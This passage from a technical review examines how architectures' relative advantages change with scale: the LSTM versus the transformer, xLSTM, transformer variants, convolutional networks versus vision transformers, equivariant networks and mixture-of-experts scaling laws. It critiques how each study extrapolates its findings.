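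The old-style transformer's exponent is almost as large as the modern one's, so nearly all of the change in slope came with the original transformer, not with later refinements to its components. The experiment can't show which part of the transformer was responsible, because even the old-style version has attention, several layers, residual connections and normalization, and this LSTM had none of these.

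These figures come from the revised version of the paper, dated November 2026. The first version, from a year earlier, put the two gaps at 6.28 and 26, and estimated total algorithmic progress up to 2023 at a factor of 6,930, compared with 3,360 in the revision. The old figures still circulate. Epoch AI's essay on software progress, for example, quotes the 26-fold gap and a gain of over 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. In the revision, the gaps at small scale rose slightly while the extrapolated total fell by half, so the small-scale results evidently don't constrain the total very well.

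### Progress depends on the reference model

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach's team could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding published estimates for changes they had not tested.

At the compute of the largest models of 2023, their estimate is 3,360-fold, the product of three parts:

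| Change | Estimated gain by 2023 | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of compute between parameters and tokens | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two gains depend on scale. The estimate is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. The difference might come from better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements that the experiments did not cover.

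The transformer, invented in 2017, thus accounts for most of the estimated progress, and its value kept rising because labs trained larger models. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the reference model. In the series of mixture-of-experts models, the design stays the same and only the size increases from year to year. The series' gain over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year because LSTMs fall further behind at larger sizes, while its gain over ordinary transformers stays constant. Against a third reference, an old-style transformer with the compute allocation that Kaplan and colleagues recommended, the growth rate changes with scale, because the extra compute that this allocation requires first falls and then rises.

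All three rates can be correct because they measure different things. A comparison with the LSTM shows how much compute a lab saves by avoiding a design it would never consider today. To find out whether researchers discovered anything useful this year, one has to compare their best design with last year's at the same compute. The gain also differs for someone who trains small models, for whom it has been less than 100-fold since 2012 by these estimates.

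According to Epoch AI's essay, scale dependence probably explains part of the fast progress that other studies measured, but models also improved over the preceding year even though training compute grew little. Better data explains this improvement more easily than an old invention whose value rises with compute.

### How far the curves can be trusted

The essay's main objection to the experiments is that their results were extrapolated too far. It describes transformer runs of up to about 10^18 FLOP and LSTM runs below 10^17, but the first version drew conclusions about 10^23, five orders of magnitude beyond the largest transformer run and about six beyond the largest LSTM run. The change in slope might hold only over some range of compute.

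Even the 29-fold gap involves some extrapolation. By the published fits, the transformer needs about 3 × 10^16 FLOP to reach that loss and the LSTM nearly 10^18, but the largest LSTM in the revised study used only about 10^17 FLOP by the 6·N·D rule. The 7.9-fold gap lies within the measured range but also comes from the fitted curves, whereas the individual training runs give a 5.9-fold gap.

Small errors in the exponents also matter a great deal over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in each direction. If the altered curve must still match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain by 2023 ranges from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. The wider range is too pessimistic because those curves no longer fit the data, but even the narrower one spans a factor of 74. They report that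 the two scale-dependent changes make up most of the progress in both cases.

The LSTM may also have needed more tuning. The 2017 recipe was designed for small datasets that a model trains on many times, and it included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent memorization. Turning dropout off lowered the loss of an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters from 6.5 to 5.9. According to the LSTM's scaling curve, achieving the same improvement with more compute would take about eight times as much, which is as large as the entire 7.9-fold gap. The team fixed this problem but left other settings from the old recipe, such as the weight decay, unchanged.

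A handicap that hurts the LSTM equally at every size would not explain why the gap grows, but two other choices could. The first is that the LSTM's training corrections reached back only 32 tokens, so it was never directly trained to remember anything for longer. That probably hurts a good model more than a poor one. The second is that the LSTM had only one layer. Two layers did worse at every size the team tried, but Droppo and Elibol found that the best LSTMs had one layer for every 256 units of width, which would mean four layers for an LSTM with 1,024 units. The extrapolation to 2023 is therefore for an enormous single-layer LSTM, which nobody would build.

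The short passages, however, may have narrowed the gap, because an LSTM has less to remember in 128 tokens of text than in the 1,024-token passages Kaplan and colleagues used.

### Separate evidence from speech and translation

Droppo and Elibol, at Amazon Alexa, found the same pattern in speech. They trained LSTMs and transformers on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands and questions to predict the next fraction of a second of sound. Their LSTMs were less basic, with layer normalization and with residual connections in all layers but the first. Droppo and Elibol chose the ratio of width to depth separately for each architecture but used the same learning rate schedule for both.

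The exponents were 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, with the same irreducible loss for both. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute for an LSTM and 34 times as much for a transformer. The LSTMs did better at small sizes, so in this case the transformer starts behind and overtakes them.

Exponents from speech and text are not directly comparable, but the ratio of the two exponents within each study determines how fast the transformer's gain grows with compute. Tenfold more compute multiplies the gain by 1.4 in speech and by 1.9 in Gundlach's text experiments. Over six orders of magnitude, the gain grows by a factor of about 8 in speech and 48 in text. The advantage grows in both studies, but the rates differ enough to change any estimate for frontier models severalfold.

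In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) put the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold. They based this on the translation results in the original transformer paper and did not train an LSTM themselves. One transformer matched or beat an earlier system with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^19, and a larger one used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to do about as well as an earlier system that used 1.2 × 10^21. The second earlier system was not an LSTM but an ensemble of convolutional networks, which uses compute wastefully because it combines the predictions of several separately trained models. Two such ratios also can't show that the gain grows. For that, the team relied on the speech results and on the argument that parallel processing lets a transformer make better use of large amounts of compute.

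Their own experiments tested other components in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps, and the gain is the number of steps the baseline took divided by the number the modified model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. (If a model never got that far, they used its own best loss as the target.)

| Component | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
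|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Rotary encoding represents word order by rotating queries and keys, and FlashAttention computes ordinary attention faster without changing the result. Sanderson et al. call both compute-independent, meaning that they help at every scale. They classify two other components as compute-dependent: multi-query attention, in which all attention heads share one set of keys and values, and sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens.

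The results support that division less well than the team suggests. The combined gain of the supposedly compute-independent components fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The figures for sparse attention are also inconsistent. In the larger model it reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), so by the team's definition its gain should be at least 1, but they report 0.96. The figures for multi-query attention have the same inconsistency, by a much smaller margin. Two model sizes this close together also can't establish a trend.

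In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, team member Josephson (2025) estimated that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain in efficiency. This estimate gives Gundlach's breakdown less support than it appears to, because it rests mainly on published results for the transformer and a few designs derived from it. Josephson acknowledges that the team classified advances partly from the literature and did not test them across many scales.

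### Do modern recurrent designs close the gap?

Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, process text by repeatedly updating a memory. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out recurrent designs from after 2018, and at least one of these, the xLSTM, seems to have closed the gap in loss. It keeps the LSTM's gates and fixed-size memory but changes the two features that limited the LSTM. Its memory is a set of matrices instead of a single list of numbers, so it can store much more. Its gates depend only on the current input and not on the previous output, so the hardware can process many positions at once during training.

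Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared the xLSTM with a Llama 2-style transformer in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and used up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly a million times as much as Gundlach's largest LSTM. At equal compute, the xLSTM had the lower loss across the whole range. Some members of the team, including Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, work for NXAI, which develops the xLSTM. Both architectures also used a training recipe from an earlier xLSTM model, which may have put the transformer at a disadvantage.

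The xLSTM's advantage seems to come from needing less compute at a given size. When Beck and colleagues divided each compute budget optimally between model size and training data, xLSTMs and transformers of the same size had about the same loss. But attention takes a lot of compute on the 8,192-token passages they used, so the same budget can train a larger xLSTM. The advantage grows with passage length.

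It is harder to say whether the xLSTM's advantage also changes with compute. The fitted exponents are 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for the xLSTM at 22 training tokens per parameter, and the transformer's is also slightly larger at the other four ratios where both were fitted. Taken literally, this means the xLSTM's advantage slowly shrinks. However, the fits leave out the irreducible loss, and that omission alone could produce the difference. Because the xLSTM has the lower loss, a larger share of its loss is irreducible, so its curve looks flatter even if its advantage in compute is constant. The omission also means the exponents are not comparable with Gundlach's.

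Recurrence and a fixed-size memory therefore do not fully explain why the LSTM scaled badly. The 352-fold figure uses the plain LSTM as its reference, and most of it would disappear if the reference were as good as the xLSTM. But Beck and colleagues did not test their models on downstream tasks, so the xLSTM's low loss could hide an inability to retrieve a particular word from earlier in a text. Zhao and colleagues suspected this weakness in sigmoid attention, and it is also the most likely failure of a fixed-size memory.

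## Architectures whose ranking changes with model or data size

Transformers perform far better than LSTMs in language models of any practical size, but architectures that perform more similarly at small scale can change rank as the models grow. Much of the evidence for this comes from a comparison of transformer variants on text and from years of comparisons between convolutional networks and transformers on images.

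### Transformer variants at five sizes

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues made the same kind of comparison as Narang and colleagues, but at several model sizes instead of one. They trained more than 100 models in a T5 codebase at Google. They count ten architectures, though their main results cover the ordinary transformer and eleven alternatives. They trained each model on web text for the same number of steps as in the earlier study, then fine-tuned it on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language understanding tasks, and on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions.

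Tay and colleagues scaled most designs in the same way as the ordinary transformer, which went from 16 million parameters, with four layers each in its encoder and decoder, to 2.9 billion, with 24 layers each. Some designs didn't fit this plan. Repeating the Universal Transformer's layer more times added compute but no parameters and didn't improve its results, so they made its feed-forward network much wider instead. ALBERT, which shares one set of weights among all its layers, stopped at 34 million parameters because a version as large as the others would have needed far too much compute. Only the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, exceeded three billion parameters. Tay and colleagues put the top of their range at 40 billion, but the largest model in their main results has 29.6 billion, and they warn that they scaled it badly.

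Tay and colleagues note in the version published in 2023 that they kept the amount of training text fixed. Their study therefore shows what happens as models grow but not as data grows, and the larger models saw less text per parameter.

The table gives the validation loss of the ordinary transformer and four alternatives. A mixture of softmaxes combines several output distributions into one. The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, mixes attention with convolutions. Lightweight convolution replaces attention with a learned weighted average over nearby tokens. The MLP-Mixer replaces attention in the encoder with learned weights that do not depend on what the tokens are.

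| Size | Transformer | Mixture of softmaxes | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolution | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.37 | 2.45 | 2.50 | – |
| Small | 2.02 | 1.98 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.70 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 1.90 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.75 | 1.61 |

Lightweight convolution falls behind the transformer most clearly as models grow. Its tiny version almost matched the transformer at the same compute. Its XL version needed 77 trillion operations per forward pass to reach a loss of 1.75, which the transformer reached with 11.4 trillion. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain over lightweight convolution rose from about 1.1 at the tiny size to 6.8 at XL.

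Tay and colleagues give the Evolved Transformer as an example of a design that does well when small and then falls behind. Its tiny version beat the transformer by 0.02 in loss and 0.2 points on SuperGLUE, while its XL version trailed by 0.06 and 3.2 points. But the tiny version also used 8 percent more compute. Judging by how fast the transformer itself improves between the tiny and small sizes, that extra compute is enough to explain the whole lead, so the Evolved Transformer probably never led at equal compute.

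The mixture of softmaxes had a lower loss than the transformer at every size, but its XL version is listed as using 112 trillion operations, compared with 63.8 trillion for the transformer. If those counts are right, a transformer with the same compute would probably have had a lower loss than the mixture of softmaxes. The two models trained at nearly the same speed, though, so the real difference in compute may be smaller.

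To compare how designs scale, Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to each design's performance against its compute. For loss, the ordinary transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54. The Universal Transformer had 0.50, lightweight convolution and the MLP-Mixer 0.32, and the Performer, which uses a cheaper approximation of attention, 0.25. ALBERT had the shallowest, at 0.08. They concluded that the ordinary transformer scales best, even though it is not the best at every size.

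These slopes are a poor guide for choosing a design, and they are not scaling exponents. Loss curves flatten as compute grows, so a straight line fitted to them is less steep for a design that starts with a low loss or covers a higher range of compute. The Switch Transformer has a slope of only 0.23, yet its base version reached a loss of 1.66 with about 11 percent more compute than the transformer needed to reach 1.75. Its slope is low both because its small models did well and because its largest model was scaled badly.

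### Equal loss, unequal task scores

The ranking also depends on whether one measures loss or task performance. Three of the models had the same loss, 1.61, but different SuperGLUE scores. The large transformer scored 78.3. The XL Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the encoder, scored 68.0, and the XL MLP-Mixer scored 58.9. Zhao and colleagues found a similar mismatch between loss and task performance for sigmoid attention, but at a single size.

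Two designs had a lower loss at larger sizes but did worse on tasks. From the small to the large version, the MLP-Mixer's loss fell from 2.15 to 1.73 while its GLUE score dropped from 65.4 to 52.2. ALBERT's loss fell from 2.36 to 2.20 while its SQuAD score dropped from 77.1 to 27.3. Tay and colleagues suggest that SuperGLUE tasks often require the encoder to compare words in two different texts, which convolutions are not equipped to do. This would explain lightweight convolution's low scores, and perhaps the MLP-Mixer's, since its weights can't adapt to the content either. It does not explain ALBERT's, since ALBERT has ordinary attention. Tay and colleagues think their version of ALBERT may have been harder to scale because it also shares weights between the encoder and the decoder.

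Some of these reversals are probably noise. A transformer with gated linear units scored 4.0 points below the ordinary transformer on SuperGLUE at the large size, despite a lower loss, and then 1.4 points above it at the XL size. No plausible effect of scale produces this pattern. It suggests that a single fine-tuning run can be several points off, so small changes in ranking in this study are weak evidence. The 20-point differences at equal loss are much harder to attribute to noise. The team also acknowledges that other hyperparameters might have made some of the failed designs work at larger sizes.

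### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The best-known crossover is in computer vision, where convolutional networks dominated until about 2020. These networks process an image with filters, small grids of weights (often three by three) that slide across the image and compute the same weighted sum at every position. This design builds in two assumptions. Locality means the network combines neighbouring pixels first and distant ones only in later layers. Translation equivariance means a pattern gets the same response wherever it appears, so a filter that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it everywhere.

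*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) replaced all this with an almost unmodified transformer. The Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token. Any patch can attend to any other from the first layer on. At the start of training, the model has no information about which patches are neighbours and must learn this from data.

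"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" reports how models pretrained on three datasets performed on ImageNet, a standard image classification test. When pretrained on only ImageNet's own 1.3 million training images, vision transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets, the standard convolutional networks, of comparable size. A vision transformer with 307 million parameters reached 76.5 percent, less than the 77.9 percent of one with 86 million. The larger model reached 85.2 percent after pretraining on 14 million images, and 87.1 percent after pretraining on 303 million from Google's internal JFT collection. Fine-tuning at a higher resolution raised this to 87.8 percent, slightly above the 87.5 percent of a very large ResNet pretrained on the same collection. Pretraining the vision transformer took about a fifteenth of the chip time used for the ResNet.

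These datasets differ in content as well as size, so the team also trained on random subsets of JFT. A small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet that needed similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but it did better with 90 million or more. A larger pair of models showed the same reversal.

The ranking changed with the amount of data, but once data was plentiful, the vision transformer's advantage barely changed with compute. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the full JFT collection with various compute budgets. A ResNet needed 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP to reach about 80.7 percent accuracy, and a vision transformer needed 5.5 × 10^19. To reach about 87.2 percent, they needed 3.3 × 10^21 and 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP respectively. The vision transformer therefore needed about half as much compute at both ends of the range.

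### A stronger convolutional network

The 2020 experiment compared the Vision Transformer, then new, with an older architecture. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind objected that many papers on vision transformers used weak convolutional baselines, typically the original ResNet, and that nobody had trained convolutional networks with as much compute as the best vision transformers. They trained NFNets, a convolutional design about as old as the Vision Transformer, on about four billion labelled images. They left the architecture unchanged and tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate.

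| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pretraining (TPU-v4 core hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3 | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2 | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3 | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45 | 280,000 |

The convolutional network still performed as well as vision transformers when trained on over ten times as many images as in the 2020 study. Smith and colleagues found no strong evidence that pretrained vision transformers do better in a fair comparison.

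The match is close but not exact. The vision transformers' scores came from other papers, and those models were trained on an earlier, three-billion-image version of the dataset. Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' training times by running the original code on the newer chips, for which they had optimized the NFNets. On the older TPU-v3 chips, the NFNet would have needed about 250,000 core hours (the paper prints 250, apparently an error), somewhat more than the two smaller vision transformers. All four models also scored within 0.25 points of each other on a single test, so the results reveal little about how they differ.

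Other researchers had reached similar conclusions at smaller scale. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that combines many existing design improvements and competes well with vision transformers that process images at several resolutions. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), later work found that even ResNets reach similar accuracy to vision transformers when trained with modern methods.

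In 2025 and 2026, researchers used both architectures, often for different purposes. The main model in Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) is a vision transformer with seven billion parameters. Meta's researchers trained smaller vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks to imitate it. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) gives the ConvNeXt versions' sizes as 29 to 198 million parameters and describes them as designed for use on devices. Meta's choice of a transformer for its largest model doesn't show that a convolutional network of that size would have been worse. Transformers also have a practical advantage, mentioned by Smith and colleagues, because similar components can process text as well as images.

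Medical imaging gives a more direct comparison. *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) pretrained both architectures on 2.1 million three-dimensional scans. Enlarging the transformer from 205 to 674 million parameters improved it substantially. Enlarging the convolutional network from 102 to 696 million helped only on two detection tasks, so the team kept the smaller version. It still beat the large transformer across 34 datasets at segmentation (marking the exact outline of an organ or tumour), and it took about 500 GPU hours to train, compared with 12,500 for the transformer. The transformer did better at classifying whole scans, finding similar ones and writing reports, so the ranking of the two architectures depended on the task.

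### How a built-in assumption can cause a crossover

The usual explanation for the crossover in vision is that an inductive bias, an assumption built into the architecture, supplies information that a small dataset lacks. With enough data, a flexible model can learn the same information, so the assumption becomes redundant or, if it is partly false, limits what the model can learn.

A simple model separates these two outcomes. Suppose the loss of a flexible architecture falls with the number of training examples D as

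L_flexible = E + B/D^β

and that of an architecture with a built-in assumption as

L_biased = E + R + k·B/D^β

Here k is a number below 1 that reflects how much the assumption saves the model from having to learn, and R is the extra loss from cases where the assumption is false. Setting the two losses equal gives the size of dataset at which the flexible architecture overtakes:

D* = ((1 - k)·B/R)^(1/β)

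The crossover comes later when the assumption helps more and is wrong less often. If the assumption is always true, R is zero and the curves never cross. The gap in loss still shrinks towards zero, but at every scale the flexible model needs k^(-1/β) times as many examples to match the model with the assumption. That is about 12 times as many if k is 0.5 and β is 0.28, the value from the best-known language model fit. The assumption becomes redundant only in the sense that its benefit is hard to see in the loss, since a model without it still needs more examples to do as well.

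The 2020 vision experiments fit this account well. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the position vectors of nearby image patches had become similar during training, so the model had learned the spatial layout that is built into a convolutional network. Giving the model each patch's row and column didn't improve it.

"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" also tested hybrids, in which a convolutional network processes the image before a transformer does. A hybrid trained with 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP reached 84.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet, while a vision transformer trained with twice the compute reached 84.2 percent. At about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, a hybrid and a vision transformer both reached 87.1 percent, so the convolutional network improved accuracy at the smaller compute budget but not at the larger one.

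In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) saw a similar pattern in over 600 vision models. They measured how well each model's internal activity predicts recordings from human and monkey brains. With little pretraining, a convolutional network modelled on the visual system predicted the recordings well, while vision transformers lagged. With more pretraining, the gaps narrowed and some vision transformers moved ahead. But this measure levels off for all architectures, so some of the convergence may only reflect a shared ceiling.

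### Where the explanation falls short

The NFNet results are hard to reconcile with the claim that built-in assumptions about images limit a model's performance on large datasets. NFNets assume locality and translation equivariance, just as ResNets do. If these assumptions held ResNets back on 300 million images, they should have held NFNets back even more on four billion. The assumptions probably do little harm in image classification, and the ResNets probably performed worse because of other features of their design or training.

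The crossover point can also depend on how the models are trained. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* describes how Touvron and colleagues disputed that vision transformers need huge datasets. Their model, DeiT, learned partly by imitating a trained convolutional network, so it could pick up some of what that network's built-in assumptions had helped it learn. In the 2020 subset experiment, the vision transformers had no extra protection against overfitting on the smaller subsets. Better training might have let them overtake the ResNets with far fewer images.

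Tay and colleagues increased the size of the model but not the amount of data, so the results on text need a different explanation. Lightweight convolution fell further behind in the larger models, even though they had less text per parameter. If built-in assumptions mattered only when data was scarce, it should have held up well there. As with the LSTM, the likely reason is that larger models have more to gain from distant words, which a convolution handles badly. ALBERT's shared weights limit what the model can store, whatever the amount of data.

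Physics provides the strongest counterexamples, because some of its symmetries are exact. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network has this rule built in, and the rule always holds.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends et al., 2024) compares an equivariant transformer with an ordinary one at predicting how colliding rigid objects move. With few distinct training examples, the equivariant model did better, but randomly rotating and shifting the examples largely closed the gap, which fits the idea that data can replace a built-in assumption. When data was practically unlimited, however, the equivariant model stayed ahead by a similar factor at every compute budget from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP. Its advantage in FLOP might not carry over to training time, because its many small operations used the hardware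 poorly.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows with compute. They trained four networks on 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and forces. The scaling exponent for compute was 0.14 for the network without built-in rotational symmetry and 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40 for the three with it. By the formula for compute-equivalent gain, the best network's advantage over the unconstrained one more than quadruples each time the unconstrained network's compute grows tenfold, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM only doubled in Gundlach's experiments. The differences in exponent remained when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of FLOP. Neither randomly rotating the training examples nor adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry improved the unconstrained network's exponent.

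Symmetry is probably not the only cause. The network with an exponent of 0.26 uses only distances and angles, which do not change under rotation, but it processes four atoms at a time. It scaled better than the network with an exponent of 0.17, which handles directions explicitly but processes fewer atoms at a time. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh assumed an irreducible loss of zero, and every model had to fit on a single 40-gigabyte chip. The exponents may change in larger models, but over the range Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested, the network with the most elaborate built-in geometry gained the most from extra compute.

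## Mixture-of-experts models: a predicted fade that later studies reversed

Researchers usually guard against gains that hold only in small models by training a model ladder, a series of models of increasing size. But a ladder can also make a good design look bad. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a large ladder and predicted that mixture-of-experts models would lose their advantage over ordinary transformers beyond a certain size. Later studies found that the advantage lasts and probably grows.

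### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In an ordinary transformer, also called a dense one, every token uses all the parameters of every layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with many separate ones, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The layer then runs only the experts with the highest weights and adds up their results:

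output = Σ g_i(x)·f_i(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here f_i is expert i and g_i is its weight. With 64 experts and one chosen per token, the layer has 64 times as many feed-forward parameters as a dense layer but needs almost the same compute, because only the router adds computation. Training compute depends on the active parameters, the ones a single token uses, so researchers count them separately from total parameters.

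The choice of expert is all or nothing, so training can't adjust it gradually, but it can adjust the weights, which raises the score of an expert that helped. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, because otherwise a few experts may receive most of the tokens. Even with balanced use, each expert learns only from its share of the tokens. If 64 experts divide 130 billion tokens equally, each trains on about two billion.

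*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) added mixture-of-experts layers to LSTM language models. A model with 4,096 experts, four of them active, had 24 percent lower perplexity than models with similar compute.

### The 2022 prediction

Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues at Meta (2021) found in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* that, at modest compute budgets, sparse models matched dense ones with about a quarter of the compute, but that this advantage shrank at larger budgets. Their largest sparse model, with 1.1 trillion parameters, still beat a dense model that used the same compute.

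In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the trend. They trained 168 models, including dense baselines, with 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters and 2 to 512 experts. They compared three kinds of router: one that learns its choices and balances the load, one trained by reinforcement learning, and one that assigns experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity. They trained every model on 130 billion tokens.

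More experts helped at every size, but they helped larger models less. With the first router, doubling the number of experts lowered the loss by about 2.4 percent at 15 million active parameters and 1.3 percent at 1.3 billion. To capture this, the team fitted

log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

where N is the number of active parameters and E the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off when E is very large. The third term is the interaction. The benefit of more experts depends on b + c·log N, and in all three fits b was negative and c positive. The benefit therefore shrinks steadily as N grows and reaches zero at log N = -b/c. This gave cutoffs of 937 billion active parameters for the first router, 85 billion for the second and 83 billion for the third.

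These figures are sensitive to small errors in b and c because the ratio b/c is an exponent. The paper gives its coefficients to three decimals, and recalculating the cutoff for reinforcement learning from those yields about 32 billion instead of 85 billion. Clark and colleagues warned that an error in the second decimal of b shifts the cutoff by orders of magnitude. They also trained one larger model, with seven billion active parameters, which still clearly beat a dense model of the same size.

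### Training length

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, reached the opposite conclusion, predicting that the gain over dense models widens with compute. They trained over 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens. They attributed the earlier result to Clark and colleagues holding training length and expert size fixed.

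With a fixed amount of text, a larger model gets fewer tokens per parameter. In the 2022 series of models, the ratio fell from about 8,700 at the smallest size to 100 at the largest. At the predicted cutoff of 937 billion active parameters it would be 0.14, a ratio nobody would use to train a model. A shortage of text hurts sparse models more than dense ones because each expert is trained on only part of the text. Clark and colleagues had some direct evidence of this. When they trained 15-million-parameter models on four times as much text, the loss fell by 0.05 for the dense model and by 0.07 for a model with 512 experts.

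Krajewski and colleagues argued that dense models would overtake sparse ones if models grew while the amount of training text stayed fixed, but their own formula doesn't support this. With its published coefficients, the loss from limited data is smaller for sparse models above about 1,300 training tokens, and dense models never match them at any realistic training length.

A year later, many of the same researchers provided better support in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025). The paper fitted a single law to more than 280 dense and sparse models, with terms for active parameters, training tokens and number of experts. For any given number of experts, it reduces to the usual law in parameters and tokens. The exponents are 0.182 for parameters and 0.197 for tokens in dense models, and 0.156 and 0.265 in models with 32 experts, one of them active. Sparse models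 therefore gain less from extra parameters but more from extra text, so whether their advantage shrinks or grows with scale depends on how researchers set the training length. With training fixed at two billion tokens, the law predicts that a dense model would need twice the compute to match a 32-expert model at 100 million active parameters, but only 1.07 times at 10 billion. If each model instead has the best balance of size and training text for its compute, that factor rises from 2.9 at 10^20 FLOP to 3.4 at 10^22.

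This law can also be used to predict the results of an experiment like the 2022 one if the gain never disappeared. The table compares a 32-expert model with a dense one, both trained on 130 billion tokens. The second column is the difference in loss, and the third is how many times larger the dense model must be to close that difference. The values illustrate the method and are not measurements, since some lie outside the range of the 2025 experiments.

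| Active parameters | Sparse model's lead in loss | Dense model must be larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.13 | 3.2 |
| 130 billion | 0.07 | 4.7 |

The mixture-of-experts lead in loss shrinks as models grow, but the multiple of compute a dense model needs to match it does not. Both loss curves flatten because training on 130 billion tokens leaves some loss that no increase in model size can remove, and larger models are closer to that floor. The 2022 formula has no such floor, so under it the flattening looks like a disappearing advantage. Drawing the formula's straight line through the first two rows puts the end of the advantage at about 130 billion active parameters, within the range that Clark and colleagues reported. Under the law that generated the numbers, a dense model would still need almost five times the compute to match a mixture-of-experts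 model of that size.

If the amount of training text grows with the compute budget, the apparent fade mostly disappears. The sparse model's loss is then 4.5 percent below the dense model's at 10^20 FLOP and 4.1 percent below it at 10^22. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier scaling laws for sparse models, of which only the 2022 law lacks a term for the amount of training text.

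### Expert size

In the 2022 ladder, each expert was as large as the feed-forward network it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues split every expert into G smaller ones, calling G the granularity, and sent each token to G small experts instead of one full-size expert, so the number of active parameters stayed the same. With 64 full-size experts and one active, a token has 64 possible routes through the layer. With 128 half-size experts and two active, it has 8,128. The extra routes let the model match parameters to tokens more precisely.

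Smaller experts lowered the loss, but the router has to score more of them. In a small model with seven million active parameters, splitting each expert into 8 lowered the loss fastest in training time, while at 16 the extra routing outweighed the benefit. Larger models can use finer splitting because routing takes up a smaller share of their compute. Krajewski and colleagues estimated that the best split is 8 for 3 × 10^18 FLOP of training compute and 64 for more than about 5 × 10^24. A scaling ladder that keeps experts at full size therefore puts its largest sparse models at the greatest disadvantage.

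Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group disagree about the trend in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). They trained over 300 models and found that the best expert size stayed about the same from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, with worse results on either side. Part of the conflict comes from how the teams define granularity. By Krajewski and colleagues' definition, the Ant Group optimum is about 16 to 24. Krajewski and colleagues' main experiments stopped at 16, so they would have seen mostly the range where smaller experts improve results. At larger scale, *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) reports that smaller experts still helped in models with up to 56 billion total and 17 billion active parameters, especially with longer training.

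Training length matters more than expert size for the predicted fade, because Ludziejewski and colleagues kept their experts at full size and still found a gain that grows with compute.

### How large the gain is

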